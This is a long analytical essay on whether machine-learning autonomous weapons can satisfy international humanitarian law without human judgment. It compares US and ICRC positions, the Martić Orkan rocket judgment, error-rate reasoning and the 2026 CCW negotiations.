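# Can technical research make learned weapons lawful without human judgment?

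## What the law asks of a weapon and of the person who uses it

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. A landmine is a simple example, because the victim's step sets it off and nobody chooses the victim. The close-in guns that defend warships against incoming missiles are a more complex one. A learned weapon is an autonomous weapon whose selection of targets depends on a model trained on data. Its makers train a computer program on many examples of, say, tanks and trucks, and the program's response to new sensor readings then determines what the weapon attacks.

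International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to all of these weapons. Apart from the treaties on mines, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026, that treaty's review conference gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. The lawfulness of a learned weapon therefore still depends mostly on general rules. The United States and some other governments think that careful engineering, testing and a responsible commander can satisfy those rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian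 organisation whose mandate includes promoting IHL, thinks they require human control, meaning the power to understand, limit, supervise and stop a weapon.

### Three duties, and who owes them

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC considers the core rules customary law, which also binds states that are not parties to the treaty. The United States is not a party, but it accepts that it has duties of distinction and proportionality. Lawyers group the rules under three principles.

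Distinction means that a party to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, contrasts a tank, which contributes by its nature, with a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective while it is used this way and a civilian object again afterwards, although it may look the same throughout. People's status can change too. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, and a soldier gains protection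 by surrendering or by losing consciousness from a wound.

Proportionality limits attacks even on lawful targets. It forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a mobile radar. If the radar is in an empty field, proportionality raises no difficulty. If it is beside an occupied block of flats, it is still a military objective, but the commander must estimate how many residents the blast would kill or injure and weigh that against the military advantage of destroying the radar. The law gives no formula for comparing the two. The military advantage can also depend on the wider campaign. The ICRC accepts that a strike on one radar may count for more when it is part of a concerted attack on an air-defence system.

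The rules on precautions in attack require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander might have two weapons that could each destroy the same target, one that selects and strikes too fast for anyone to intervene and another that lets an operator watch and abort. The ICRC argues that the rules may require the commander to use the slower weapon if it is a practicable choice and would spare civilians.

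All these duties fall on people, and both sides of the wider dispute agree on this. The Protocol addresses several precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a United States working paper for the Geneva talks, states that machines are not persons under the law. It notes that armed forces have used homing missiles for many years, and nobody has required the missile to work out whether its target is a military objective. The person who employs the weapon must see to that. Which person is responsible depends on the duty. For example, the commander in charge of an attack determines whether a warning is feasible. Engineers do not take over the commander's duties, though the paper allows that domestic law could hold them to account for wrongdoing in development or testing.

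A commander's judgment is a forecast, and the legal test is whether the decision was reasonable given the information available at the time, regardless of what happened next. This matters for learned weapons because much of the information available to their users consists of test results.

### Judging the weapon and judging the attack

Lawyers ask two separate questions about any weapon. The first is whether its design makes it indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or that its effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Such a weapon is unlawful no matter who uses it. The second is whether a particular attack with the weapon, in a particular place, was lawful. For example, a soldier can commit a crime with a rifle, even though a rifle's design easily passes the first test.

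States are supposed to settle the design question before they field a weapon. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges parties to review whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts such reviews as a matter of policy. An authorised Defense Department lawyer reviews each intended purchase of a weapon, and lawyers review certain autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The ICRC adds that a state must review a weapon again after any modification that alters its function or effects. On that reasoning, retraining that changed which objects a learned weapon attacks would require another legal review.

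The American and ICRC tests differ slightly. The American paper's test is whether the weapon can be used lawfully "under any set of circumstances and in particular the intended concept of employment". The ICRC's is whether it can be used lawfully in *all* of the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A recogniser that works well in open desert but badly in towns would pass the American test if the armed force means to use it in the desert, and perhaps even if it does not. Under the ICRC's test, the result would depend on whether its expected use includes towns. A reviewer could remove most of this difference by writing down the conditions of use (the target types, area, duration, surroundings and number of attacks for which the weapon is cleared), since both tests would then apply to the same situations.

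Lawyers can judge whether a particular attack is lawful only if they know the facts of the operation. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike enemy troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Activating it there would be an indiscriminate attack, even though the weapon may be lawful to use elsewhere. Autonomy also makes it harder to define an attack. If a weapon loiters for an hour and strikes four vehicles, opinions differ on whether that is one attack or four, and on whether an attack starts at launch or at each strike. The ICRC considers each selection and strike an attack, and holds that each begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last moment at which a person can assess anything.

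### How a court reasoned about the Orkan rocket

On 2 and 3 May 1995, in response to a Croatian offensive, Serb forces of the breakaway Republic of Serbian Krajina fired M-87 Orkan rockets into Zagreb. The rockets killed seven people and injured 214, of whom 207 were civilians. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Milan Martić, the republic's president, for ordering the attacks, among other crimes. The trial judgment of June 2007, reprinted in Ukraine's *Volume XIV of the Annexes to the Memorial* (2018) as part of a later case before the International Court of Justice, shows how the judges used the weapon's technical figures to reach a legal conclusion.

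The defence argued that Zagreb contained military targets, including the Ministry of Defence and an airport with a military purpose. The judges answered that these targets were irrelevant, given the nature of the rocket, the Orkan, which is unguided. Each rocket fired at Zagreb carried 288 bomblets, and each bomblet held 420 metal pellets with a lethal range of ten metres. The warhead opens 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground and scatters its bomblets over about two hectares. The farther the rocket flies, the less certain it is where the warhead will open. The crews fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away, around the rocket's maximum range of 50 kilometres, where the error is about 1,000 metres in any direction.

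One witness said the Ministry of Defence complex measured 300 by 400 metres, so a rocket aimed at its centre could have opened some 800 metres beyond the fence. Consistent with this, the rockets hit only one of the three targets that the Serb command reported firing at. That was the airport, where one bomblet landed in a parking lot.

The judges concluded that an unguided rocket with such a wide spread, fired from so far away, could not hit a particular target. They called it an indiscriminate weapon whose use in densely populated areas will cause severe casualties. They also found that by 2 May the people involved knew the effects of firing the Orkan at Zagreb, and that after that day's news coverage nobody could have doubted those effects before the second attack. From the character of the weapon and Martić's knowledge of its effects, they found that he had wilfully made the civilian population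 the object of attack. He was sentenced to thirty-five years for this and many other crimes, according to the legal notice *ICTY* (2008), published on the day the tribunal's Appeals Chamber gave its judgment.

The trial judges mixed the two legal questions. They called the weapon indiscriminate, but their reasons include the firing range "in this specific instance" and the crowded city, which are facts about an attack. They also noted that the Orkan's primary military use is against soldiers and armoured vehicles, and nothing in the judgment's figures seems to rule out a lawful shot at an armoured column in empty country. It is probably safer to read the case as authority for finding an attack unlawful than as a ruling that the Orkan is unlawful everywhere.

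The judges' method carries over to other weapons, at least in outline. They had an error figure that matched the conditions of firing, evidence about the surroundings, and evidence about what the people giving orders knew. A learned weapon may err differently. Its munition can land within a metre of the aim point after the weapon has mistakenly aimed at a school bus. A court would then want to know how often the recogniser picks the wrong object in surroundings like those of the attack, which artillery range tables don't show.

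### From sensor reading to attack

Every autonomous weapon depends on a target profile, the generalised sensor pattern that triggers an attack, such as the shape or radar signature of a tank. In older weapons, an engineer writes the profile by hand. An anti-radar weapon, for example, might attack any source that transmits pulses within a certain frequency band and at certain intervals. Even if the rule is a bad one, a lawyer can read it with an engineer's help and ask which civilian objects would also satisfy it.

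A learned recogniser gets its rule from labelled examples instead of from a programmer. Engineers collect sensor recordings, often many thousands, and people label each one as showing a tank, a truck, a bus or nothing. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and at first its answers are close to guesses. A training program compares each answer with the label, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the errors on the examples are small. The finished parameters capture whatever regularities separated the labels in that collection, which may include the outline of a turret but also the colour of the ground on which the photographed tanks happened to stand.

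In use, the sensor turns a scene into an array of numbers. From this, the model calculates a score for each type of object it was trained to recognise, usually between 0 and 1, such as 0.93 for "tank" and 0.05 for "truck". The designers choose a threshold beforehand. If *x* is the sensor data, *f* the trained function and *t* the threshold, the core of the weapon is the condition *f(x) ≥ t*. The weapon attacks when the score for "tank" reaches the threshold and ordinary hand-written code confirms that the object is within the permitted area and time.

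A score of 0.93 is an output of the function. It can be read as a 93 per cent chance that the object is a tank only if someone has checked the function's scores against the real proportion of tanks and the new scenes resemble the ones used in the check.

If the designers raise the threshold, the weapon misses more tanks but attacks fewer trucks; if they lower it, the reverse happens. The share of attacks that are mistaken also depends on what is in the area. Suppose, for illustration, that at a given threshold the weapon attacks 90 per cent of the tanks it sees and 1 per cent of the civilian trucks. In an area with 20 tanks and no trucks, it attacks 18 tanks on average and nothing else. In an area with 20 tanks and 1,800 trucks, the same model at the same threshold attacks an average of 18 tanks and 18 trucks, so half its attacks are on civilians. As with the Orkan, whether the weapon can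 be used lawfully depends largely on the surroundings.

A learned profile differs from a hand-written one mainly in that people cannot read off what will trigger the weapon and have to infer it from the weapon's behaviour on samples. The inference becomes less reliable under distribution shift, when the data a model meets in use differs from the data it was trained or tested on. Some models also keep adjusting their parameters after activation, so the weapon that strikes is not exactly the one the engineers tested. Other models have fixed parameters and always produce the same score from the same data. A fixed model can still be opaque, meaning that nobody can explain why it gave that score.

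Both kinds of profile describe an object, such as a tank, but do not establish whether it has the legal status of a military objective. Tanks often have that status, and trucks much less often. If a tank's crew has climbed out with raised hands, the recogniser may identify the tank correctly while the decision to strike is wrong. A person has to link the description to the status by choosing which descriptions the weapon may act on and where.

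### Three meanings of "without human judgment"

The phrase can describe very different arrangements, and people who disagree about learned weapons often have different ones in mind.

"Without human judgment" may mean that the machine makes the legal assessment itself. Besides finding tanks, its software would determine whether a particular truck is currently a military objective, or whether the expected deaths in a nearby building are excessive. The ICRC holds that people cannot delegate these determinations to a machine. The United States does not claim that a machine can take over the duty either. Its officials regard any ability of a weapon to make such assessments as an additional feature that helps people carry out responsibilities that remain theirs.

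"Without human judgment" may mean that somebody has judged the attacks beforehand but nobody judges each strike. In this advance judgment, a commander reads the test results, considers the area and who is likely to be in it, sets limits, and concludes that the attacks the weapon may carry out will be lawful. Strike-by-strike judgment, by contrast, is a person's assessment of each target just before the weapon attacks it. The United States takes the position that advance judgment is enough. It holds that a weapon may select and engage targets on its own so long as people employ it in a discriminate and proportionate way, and that rigorous testing can give commanders a "reasonable expectation of the likely effects". The ICRC also relies on advance assessment for the autonomous weapons it would allow, but it asks the user to be satisfied that every possible strike over the whole area and period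 of activity would be lawful, and it thinks that only strict limits on targets and surroundings make this possible.

Or it may mean that someone activates the weapon without knowing what could set it off, so nobody makes a meaningful assessment. The ICRC compares this to blind firing and classes it as an indiscriminate attack. The American view also seems to rule it out, since a commander who has no idea of the weapon's likely effects cannot use it discriminately.

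Whether technical research can make learned weapons lawful without human judgment depends on what "without human judgment" means. If nobody assesses the attack, research cannot make the weapon lawful, even by improving how well it recognises targets, because the law gives duties to people and nobody is performing them. If the machine makes the legal assessment, research would have to produce software that does it well, and the law would also have to let a person rely on the result in place of their own judgment, which no experiment can establish. Engineering could matter most where a person makes the judgment in advance, as armed forces already do with missile defences and anti-vehicle mines. The quality of that judgment depends directly on how much the commander knows about what the weapon will attack. The law and the machines both affect how far the conditions of use can widen, from open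 sea to farmland to a city street, before no available evidence could support such a judgment.

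## What governments, the Red Cross and campaigners say the law requires

The United States and the ICRC both rule out activating a weapon without knowing what it will attack. They disagree about how much a commander has to know beforehand, and about whether anyone can know that much about a learned weapon outside a few simple settings. Campaigners such as Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, raise further objections, some of which would remain even if the commander knew a great deal.

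### The American argument

The United States argues, among other things, that the legal duties fall on people, so the weapon itself need not make legal determinations. This answers a common objection, that a learned weapon is unlawful because no software can tell when an attack would be excessive. Under the American working paper of 2017, a commander who expects a weapon to cause excessive civilian harm may not use it, however it selects its targets.

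The ICRC accepts that the legal duty belongs to people, so this claim alone does little to settle whether a learned weapon is lawful. It makes the answer depend entirely on what the commander knows when activating the weapon.

The United States thinks autonomous weapons are unusual in how early people can start to acquire that knowledge. A rifle's designer can do little about whom a soldier will shoot, but engineers who program a weapon's response to a combat situation can consider the legal implications while writing the program. American officials suggest they also look for ways to reduce civilian casualties. This is harder with a learned recogniser, because nobody writes its response by hand.

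The United States describes rigorous testing as a good practice that the law of war does not require "as such". But the law judges commanders on the information they had. If no rule obliges a state to produce that information, a state that tests carelessly might seem to give its commanders an easier standard to meet.

The duty to take feasible precautions narrows the gap. The ICRC reads it as requiring commanders to do everything feasible to obtain the information they need for a meaningful assessment. *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a second American working paper for the Geneva talks, makes the point more strongly than the first, calling internal review and testing "essential to implementing IHL requirements". Neither statement makes any particular test compulsory, but a commander who knows that nobody has tried the weapon in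 conditions like the present ones would have trouble defending the attack as reasonable.

The Defense Department's rules require more than the United States thinks the law does. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, according to the 2017 paper. Verification checks whether engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. The directive also calls for realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, traceable feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures to switch functions on and off. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must follow the law of war. But the directive is departmental policy, which the department can rewrite and which doesn't bind other countries. A weapon could apparently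 fail the directive's testing requirements and still be lawful to use under the American reading of the law.

The claim about malfunctions is the hardest to apply to learned weapons. The United States says that "mere accidents or equipment malfunctions are not violations of the law of war", even when they kill civilians. This is hard to dispute for a jammed fin or a faulty fuse, since the law governs people's decisions and nobody decided that the fin should jam. But if a recogniser gives a bus a score of 0.93 for "tank" and the weapon fires, no part has broken, and the function has calculated what its parameters determine. If tests had shown that the model mistakes one bus in a hundred for a tank, the commander could have predicted some wrong strikes on a busy road.

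Harm that somebody predicted and accepted isn't an accident in the ordinary sense, so it should be judged by whether accepting that error rate was reasonable. American officials concede that the standard of care is "a complex question", and they would assess it by the general practice of states and the common standards of the military profession. Those standards are still forming for learned weapons, so they are a poor guide for the first commanders who need them.

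### How the United States treats error rates

The 2019 paper divides the uses of autonomy into three cases. In the first, an operator identifies an enemy air-defence system and fires a missile, which finds that target by comparing radio emissions with a stored library of signatures. The legal analysis is almost the same as for a missile without this feature. In the second, a person considers the weapon's sensor-based assessment of a possible target before deciding whether to attack. In the third, a commander activates a weapon without knowing of any specific target. The American examples are a system that shoots down incoming rockets and a field of anti-tank mines laid at a mountain pass.

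A learned weapon searching an area for tanks belongs to the third case, but the paper's detailed discussion of errors is about the second, where a person still makes the final decision. A false positive is a civilian object that the machine classifies as a military objective. American officials think it would be reasonable to rely on the machine if its rate of false positives is very low, even compared with a person's, if intelligence reports support its assessment, and if combat is under way. If the rate is significant, if the surroundings suggest the machine is wrong, and if there is no hurry, they think the person should look for more information before striking.

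In the third case nobody is there to notice the contradiction or look further. The United States therefore asks instead that the commander intend to attack potential military objectives and that the weapon select and engage them with "sufficient reliability". The commander must also judge that the risk to civilians from activating the weapon is not excessive, and take feasible precautions. For a system that shoots down rockets, these might include warning civilian aircraft, monitoring the system, and using rounds that self-destruct in flight if they miss.

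The paper gives no figure for how much reliability is enough, and its examples are favourable because few civilian objects look like an incoming rocket. The examples support the claim that advance judgment can be lawful in some settings, but they offer much less support for a weapon that searches for military trucks where civilian trucks far outnumber them.

American officials also argue that a new system that attacks enemy forces entering an area might discriminate better than the lawful alternatives, such as a marked minefield or artillery fire meant to block the route. They suggest that using it might then even be a precaution the commander ought to take. This reasoning is sound if those really are the alternatives. If the commander could instead use a guided weapon with an operator watching, the comparison might well favour the guided weapon. The officials say only that such a system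 "could be more discriminate", and offer no measurements here.

### The ICRC's argument from every possible strike

The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the particular target or the exact time and place of a strike, but the rules still apply to each strike. The ICRC therefore demands that the user assess every possible strike in advance. Its strict limits are meant to keep the number of possible outcomes small enough to assess.

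The limit on targets exists because time passes between activation and strike. A user can rely on an advance assessment only if the target's legal status is likely to stay the same in between. The ICRC thinks this is broadly true of military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. It is not true of a hotel where troops are staying for a few nights, or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. For the bridge, someone has to work out what the enemy intends, and the ICRC doubts that a standard sensor pattern can capture the clues.

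Objects that are military objectives by nature also tend to look less like civilian objects. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to the sound, shape and direction of travel of a certain type of submarine. But a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

The ICRC concludes from this reasoning that there should be limits on how long an autonomous weapon is used, over what area, and for how many strikes in one operation. It would allow these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It also says that people should, to the maximum extent feasible, be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. It bases this last demand on the continuing duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and infers that instructions issued in advance can never be a sufficient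 precaution on their own. The United States is less strict about supervision, saying that it "might be feasible" depending on the circumstances.

The ICRC thinks that a careful legal review under existing rules should lead to many of these limits. But it also says that existing law "does not hold all the answers", and that states should write the restriction to military objectives by nature into a treaty. Its claim about current law is that users will find it "difficult, if not impossible" to be sure of hitting only military objectives if the targets are of any other kind. This is a prediction about what users can know, so evidence could in principle show it to be wrong for a particular weapon and place.

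#### Opaque systems

The ICRC's argument about opacity applies more directly to learned weapons. To direct a weapon that picks its own targets, the user has to anticipate what will set it off. If the system's workings prevent the user from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, the user can't do this, and the ICRC concludes that the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and so unlawful everywhere. The ICRC is especially worried about systems that keep learning after activation, since they may start applying force in ways the user did not foresee.

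The argument is strong when no one can predict what a weapon will do, but weaker when its behaviour can be predicted and just not explained, because the legal rule seems to require only prediction, not understanding or explanation. Suppose a model with fixed parameters had correctly separated tanks from everything else across thousands of varied trials in the same desert where an army plans to use it. A commander could anticipate its strikes there fairly well, even if no one could explain any of its scores.

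The ICRC could answer that predictions of this kind are fragile, because someone who doesn't know why a model works can't tell when it will stop working. It similarly argues that a commander who doesn't know whether a guided bomb steers by satellite signals or by laser can't judge how jamming or smoke will affect it. This is a good reason to want explanations, but on this argument they matter because they support predictions. How much explanation is needed would then depend on how much the battlefield may differ from the test range and on what the enemy does to deceive the sensor.

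The ICRC's wording varies on whether opacity makes a learned weapon indiscriminate by nature. In one place the ICRC says that it "potentially" does, and in another that it does. Its closing recommendations list weapons that incorporate machine learning among those "likely" to have unpredictable effects. The ICRC also requires users to understand the definition of the target profile, which people can't read off a learned recogniser. Applied strictly, this requirement could exclude nearly all learned weapons. But the ICRC also says that users must be able to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", and if the requirement is read in that light, it might allow a weapon with a well-tested recogniser that attacks only warships on open sea.

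#### People as targets

The ICRC is more categorical about weapons that attack people. Whether a person is a lawful target can depend on intent. It gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants to sell them for private gain, he isn't taking a direct part in hostilities and nobody may attack him. If he wants to help the enemy, he is a lawful target during the theft, though a sensor would record the same movements in both cases.

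Surrender can also be hard to recognise, because a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to shoulder it to a sensor. States disagree even about what a white flag means. Canada and the United States are among the states that take it as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium, France and others take it as surrender. The ICRC adds that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity, particularly in swarms, could violate the ban on fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

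It concludes that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of violations, and it wants a treaty to prohibit such attacks. American officials don't discuss surrender in either of the two working papers, although their example of a system that attacks "enemy forces entering an area" may well include soldiers on foot. The omission matters because a commander who knows in advance that everyone in a valley is an enemy soldier still doesn't know who will have surrendered by the time the weapon fires.

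An American official might reply that artillery has the same defect. Shells also kill soldiers who are trying to surrender out of the gunners' sight, and the law judges the gunners on what they knew. The comparison is partly sound, but an artillery commander chooses a place and a moment, whereas an autonomous weapon may stay active for hours and pick out individuals one by one, including wounded soldiers found after the fighting has moved on. Such strikes become more foreseeable the longer the weapon stays active.

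### Where campaigners go further

Stop Killer Robots wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to News's *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The ICRC proposes something similar, but the campaigners have different reasons, which make their position harder for engineers to satisfy.

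The ICRC considers control important largely because users have to anticipate and limit what the weapon does. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the Geneva expert group in March that "meaningful responsibility and accountability" are possible only with meaningful human control. An accurate weapon would not necessarily meet this condition. If it killed a family after a well-informed commander had activated it in good faith, campaigners would still ask who was accountable for the deaths. At least one government delegation has made a similar argument. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's talks, it wanted to keep the concept of human control in the text because states need to determine who would be legally responsible for a violation or a war crime.

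The United States answers that existing rules already assign responsibility. States are responsible for what their armed forces do with any weapon, and people are responsible for their own decisions to use one. American officials add that a weapon that automatically records its operation could make investigations easier. But they admit that accountability becomes "more complex" when nobody intended any wrong. The campaigners are right that this is a problem, though perhaps not one unique to autonomous weapons. When a pilot bombs the wrong building through an honest and reasonable mistake, it's also possible that nobody has committed a crime.

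Campaigners also draw on law outside IHL. Before the November 2026 conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots issued a joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). It lists among the dangers algorithmic bias and the erosion of accountability under both human rights law and IHL. Human rights law is generally stricter than IHL about killing. The ICRC's position paper leaves out human rights law, but its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that police and security forces might use anti-personnel autonomous weapons if anyone develops them. Such use would probably conflict with the rule that officials may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The UN General Assembly affirmed in a December resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), that human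 rights law applies to autonomous weapons, so this part of the campaigners' case has some official support.

Finally, campaigners object to automated killing itself. In September 2025 Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged governments "to reject the automation of killing". Better test results wouldn't answer that objection, and whether it would still hold against a flawless machine is a philosophical question as much as a legal one. It is the campaigners' weakest claim about current law, because no existing treaty rule prohibits automated killing in those words, and the groups are asking states to adopt one.

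### May a commander rely on statistics?

Much of the disagreement between the United States and the ICRC is about whether the law accepts statistical knowledge of a weapon or requires the commander to foresee each possible strike, though neither puts the question quite so bluntly. A commander with statistical knowledge knows how often the weapon errs but not which strike will be the error.

Suppose that in tests one strike in 200 hits a civilian object, that the rate is the same where the commander will use the weapon, and that errors are independent. If the commander limits the weapon to four strikes, the chance of hitting at least one civilian object is 1 − 0.995⁴, or about 2 per cent. If the commander allows 400 strikes, the chance is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, and the expected number of such hits is two.

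The American papers suggest that a commander could use the weapon in either case if an error rate of one in 200 counts as sufficiently reliable, the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, and no feasible precaution would reduce that harm further. The ICRC says users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law. Taken literally, this rules out even the four strikes, since one of them could hit a civilian object.

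But the literal reading is too strict. It would require armies to give up nearly all guided bombs, because every type sometimes fails. The ICRC doesn't seem to intend that reading either. It asks about changes that are "reasonably foreseeable" and requires users to understand the risk of error and malfunction, which involves reasoning about probabilities.

In one passage the ICRC objects to probabilities directly. It says that people can predict the behaviour of complex swarms only through "probability distributions tied to anticipated environmental inputs", and finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate effects on that basis. This isn't convincing as a general argument, because artillery range tables are also probability distributions. In the Orkan case the judges relied on an error figure of this kind, and they condemned the attack because the error was huge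 and the city was full of people. The same kind of figure would have supported the attack's lawfulness if it had shown a small error over empty ground.

There are better reasons to distrust a recogniser's error rate. A recogniser's errors depend on what is in front of the sensor, so its error rate can vary between places far more than a shell's scatter, which has much the same physical causes everywhere. Its errors also tend to repeat. Suppose all the wrong strikes in the tests involved one model of water tanker, which was rare on the test range. In a town that gets its water from such tankers, the weapon would err far more often than once in 200 strikes. The calculation above would also be badly wrong, because the errors are not independent. A commander who knew only the average error rate would not know to warn the tanker drivers.

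The United States and the ICRC also count strikes differently. The United States stresses that the rules apply to "attacks", and that one firing of a weapon may be only part of an attack. If 400 strikes make up a single attack on an armoured division, two mistaken strikes may seem minor. The ICRC counts each strike separately, and says users may assess the military advantage of several together only when they are related parts of a finite attack with defined limits.

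Even when users may combine strikes, the proportionality rule may not cover mistaken targets. It deals with incidental harm, such as the death of a resident when a bomb destroys the radar next door. A bus that the weapon mistakes for a tank is the object of the attack, so the harm to it isn't incidental. The American approach appears to include such errors in the general risk of civilian casualties, provided the weapon is sufficiently reliable, but it isn't obvious that the law permits this. When a gunner mistakes a bus for a tank, a court can ask whether the gunner's belief was reasonable at that moment. With an autonomous weapon, no person holds a mistaken belief about the bus, so a court could examine only the earlier decision to accept a certain rate of such errors.

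The law probably allows commanders to rely on statistics, because it has always allowed weapons that sometimes miss. The ICRC's stronger argument is that the statistics must come from conditions like those of the attack, and that for learned weapons such statistics may be available only in narrow settings. This is largely a factual claim, which researchers can investigate. The United States would have to accept it wherever it proved true, since the US standard depends on what commanders can reasonably expect.

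Someone who accepts the American view of the law can therefore still object to the learned weapons that armies could field now, because nobody has shown them to be reliable enough. Good enough evidence of reliability would end that objection. It would also partly answer the ICRC's complaint about unpredictable systems. It would do much less to answer the ICRC's opposition to attacks on people, which rests on facts about intent and surrender that may not exist when the commander activates the weapon.

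### What states agreed in 2026

A group of government experts worked on these questions for three years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to other diplomats the following week, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He listed its contents as a description of lethal autonomous weapons, prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. The measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its "anticipated effects" in different circumstances.

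The group described the systems it was discussing in a way that matters for learned weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates before the report's adoption that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between targets that personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, and a category of objects within which the system makes its own selection. A weapon that chooses among all the tanks in an area falls within the description. American officials drew a similar line in 2019 between a missile fired at a known target and a weapon that finds targets its user didn't know about.

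Earlier drafts also addressed foreseeability. The expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would have prohibited using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances. According to the ICRC, the draft report of July 2026 kept this prohibition and added that the functions that identify, select and engage targets must be "adequately predictable and reliable". Words like "anticipated" and "adequately" don't settle the argument about statistics. An American lawyer could say that a commander anticipates a weapon's effects by knowing its error rate, while an ICRC lawyer could say that the commander has to know what will trigger the weapon.

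But the July draft was not the final text. At the September presentation, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted that some practical guidance on how people should exercise judgment and control had been lost. The July draft had already failed to meet two of the ICRC's main demands. It did not prohibit weapons that target people, and negotiators had removed an earlier provision limiting targets to military objectives by nature.

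Shortly before the group adopted the report, Turkey said that its references to control and human judgment create no legal standards beyond existing IHL and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, a weapon may carry out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. Turkey, which like the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, added that each "must" in the report binds a state only as far as that state's existing obligations go. It denied that accepting the wording amounts to recognising customary law. On this reading, the report does not change whether advance judgment is lawful. The chair agreed to put the statement on record, which doesn't mean that other governments share Turkey's view.

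Russia said at the September presentation that human control is important for compliance with IHL, but that each state should decide what form it takes. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The United States praised the report for explaining why control and human judgment are necessary to uphold the law. All the main parties now talk about human control, including the governments that oppose a binding treaty, but they may agree on less than the shared wording suggests.

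The convention's review conference had to decide in November what to do with the report. The three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Most countries at the conference supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to a Swiss broadcaster cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference replaced it with "develop".

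The two-year mandate that states agreed on 21 November lets the expert group also recommend the instrument's legal status. A binding protocol is one option, as A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution from the previous month, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

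The experts will also return to technical questions they didn't finish in September. France and the United States both named the legal review of modified weapons as one of them. For a learned weapon, that includes when retraining changes the system enough to need another legal review.

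## Legal and philosophical arguments over whether a person must judge

Many objections to learned weapons are about errors, and better engineering could in principle answer them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told governments in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that it made little sense to ban weapons based on the technology of the time. It suggested asking instead what part people should still have in decisions to kill if technology had no limits.

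To test the scholarly arguments, suppose a recogniser never erred, so that it never mistook a bus for a tank. Objections that would disappear in this case are about performance, and researchers may be able to meet them, while the rest are about something else.

A system that identifies every object correctly still does not determine whether a tank's crew is surrendering or who is in the house beside the tank. Some authors would object even to a machine that also answered those legal questions correctly every time.

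### What Article 57 says about who decides

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions in attack, several of which are addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, finds an implicit requirement of human judgment in IHL rules of this kind. Peter Asaro is a philosopher of technology and a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that wants states to consider prohibiting autonomous weapons. He argues that IHL was written for human beings, who have to interpret its rules in each situation. On his reading, the law imposes a duty to consider deliberately the lives and property an attack may destroy, rather than a specific calculation that a machine might carry out. A machine that produced the right answer would not, on this view, have fulfilled the duty, and neither would a person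 who left the answer to the machine.

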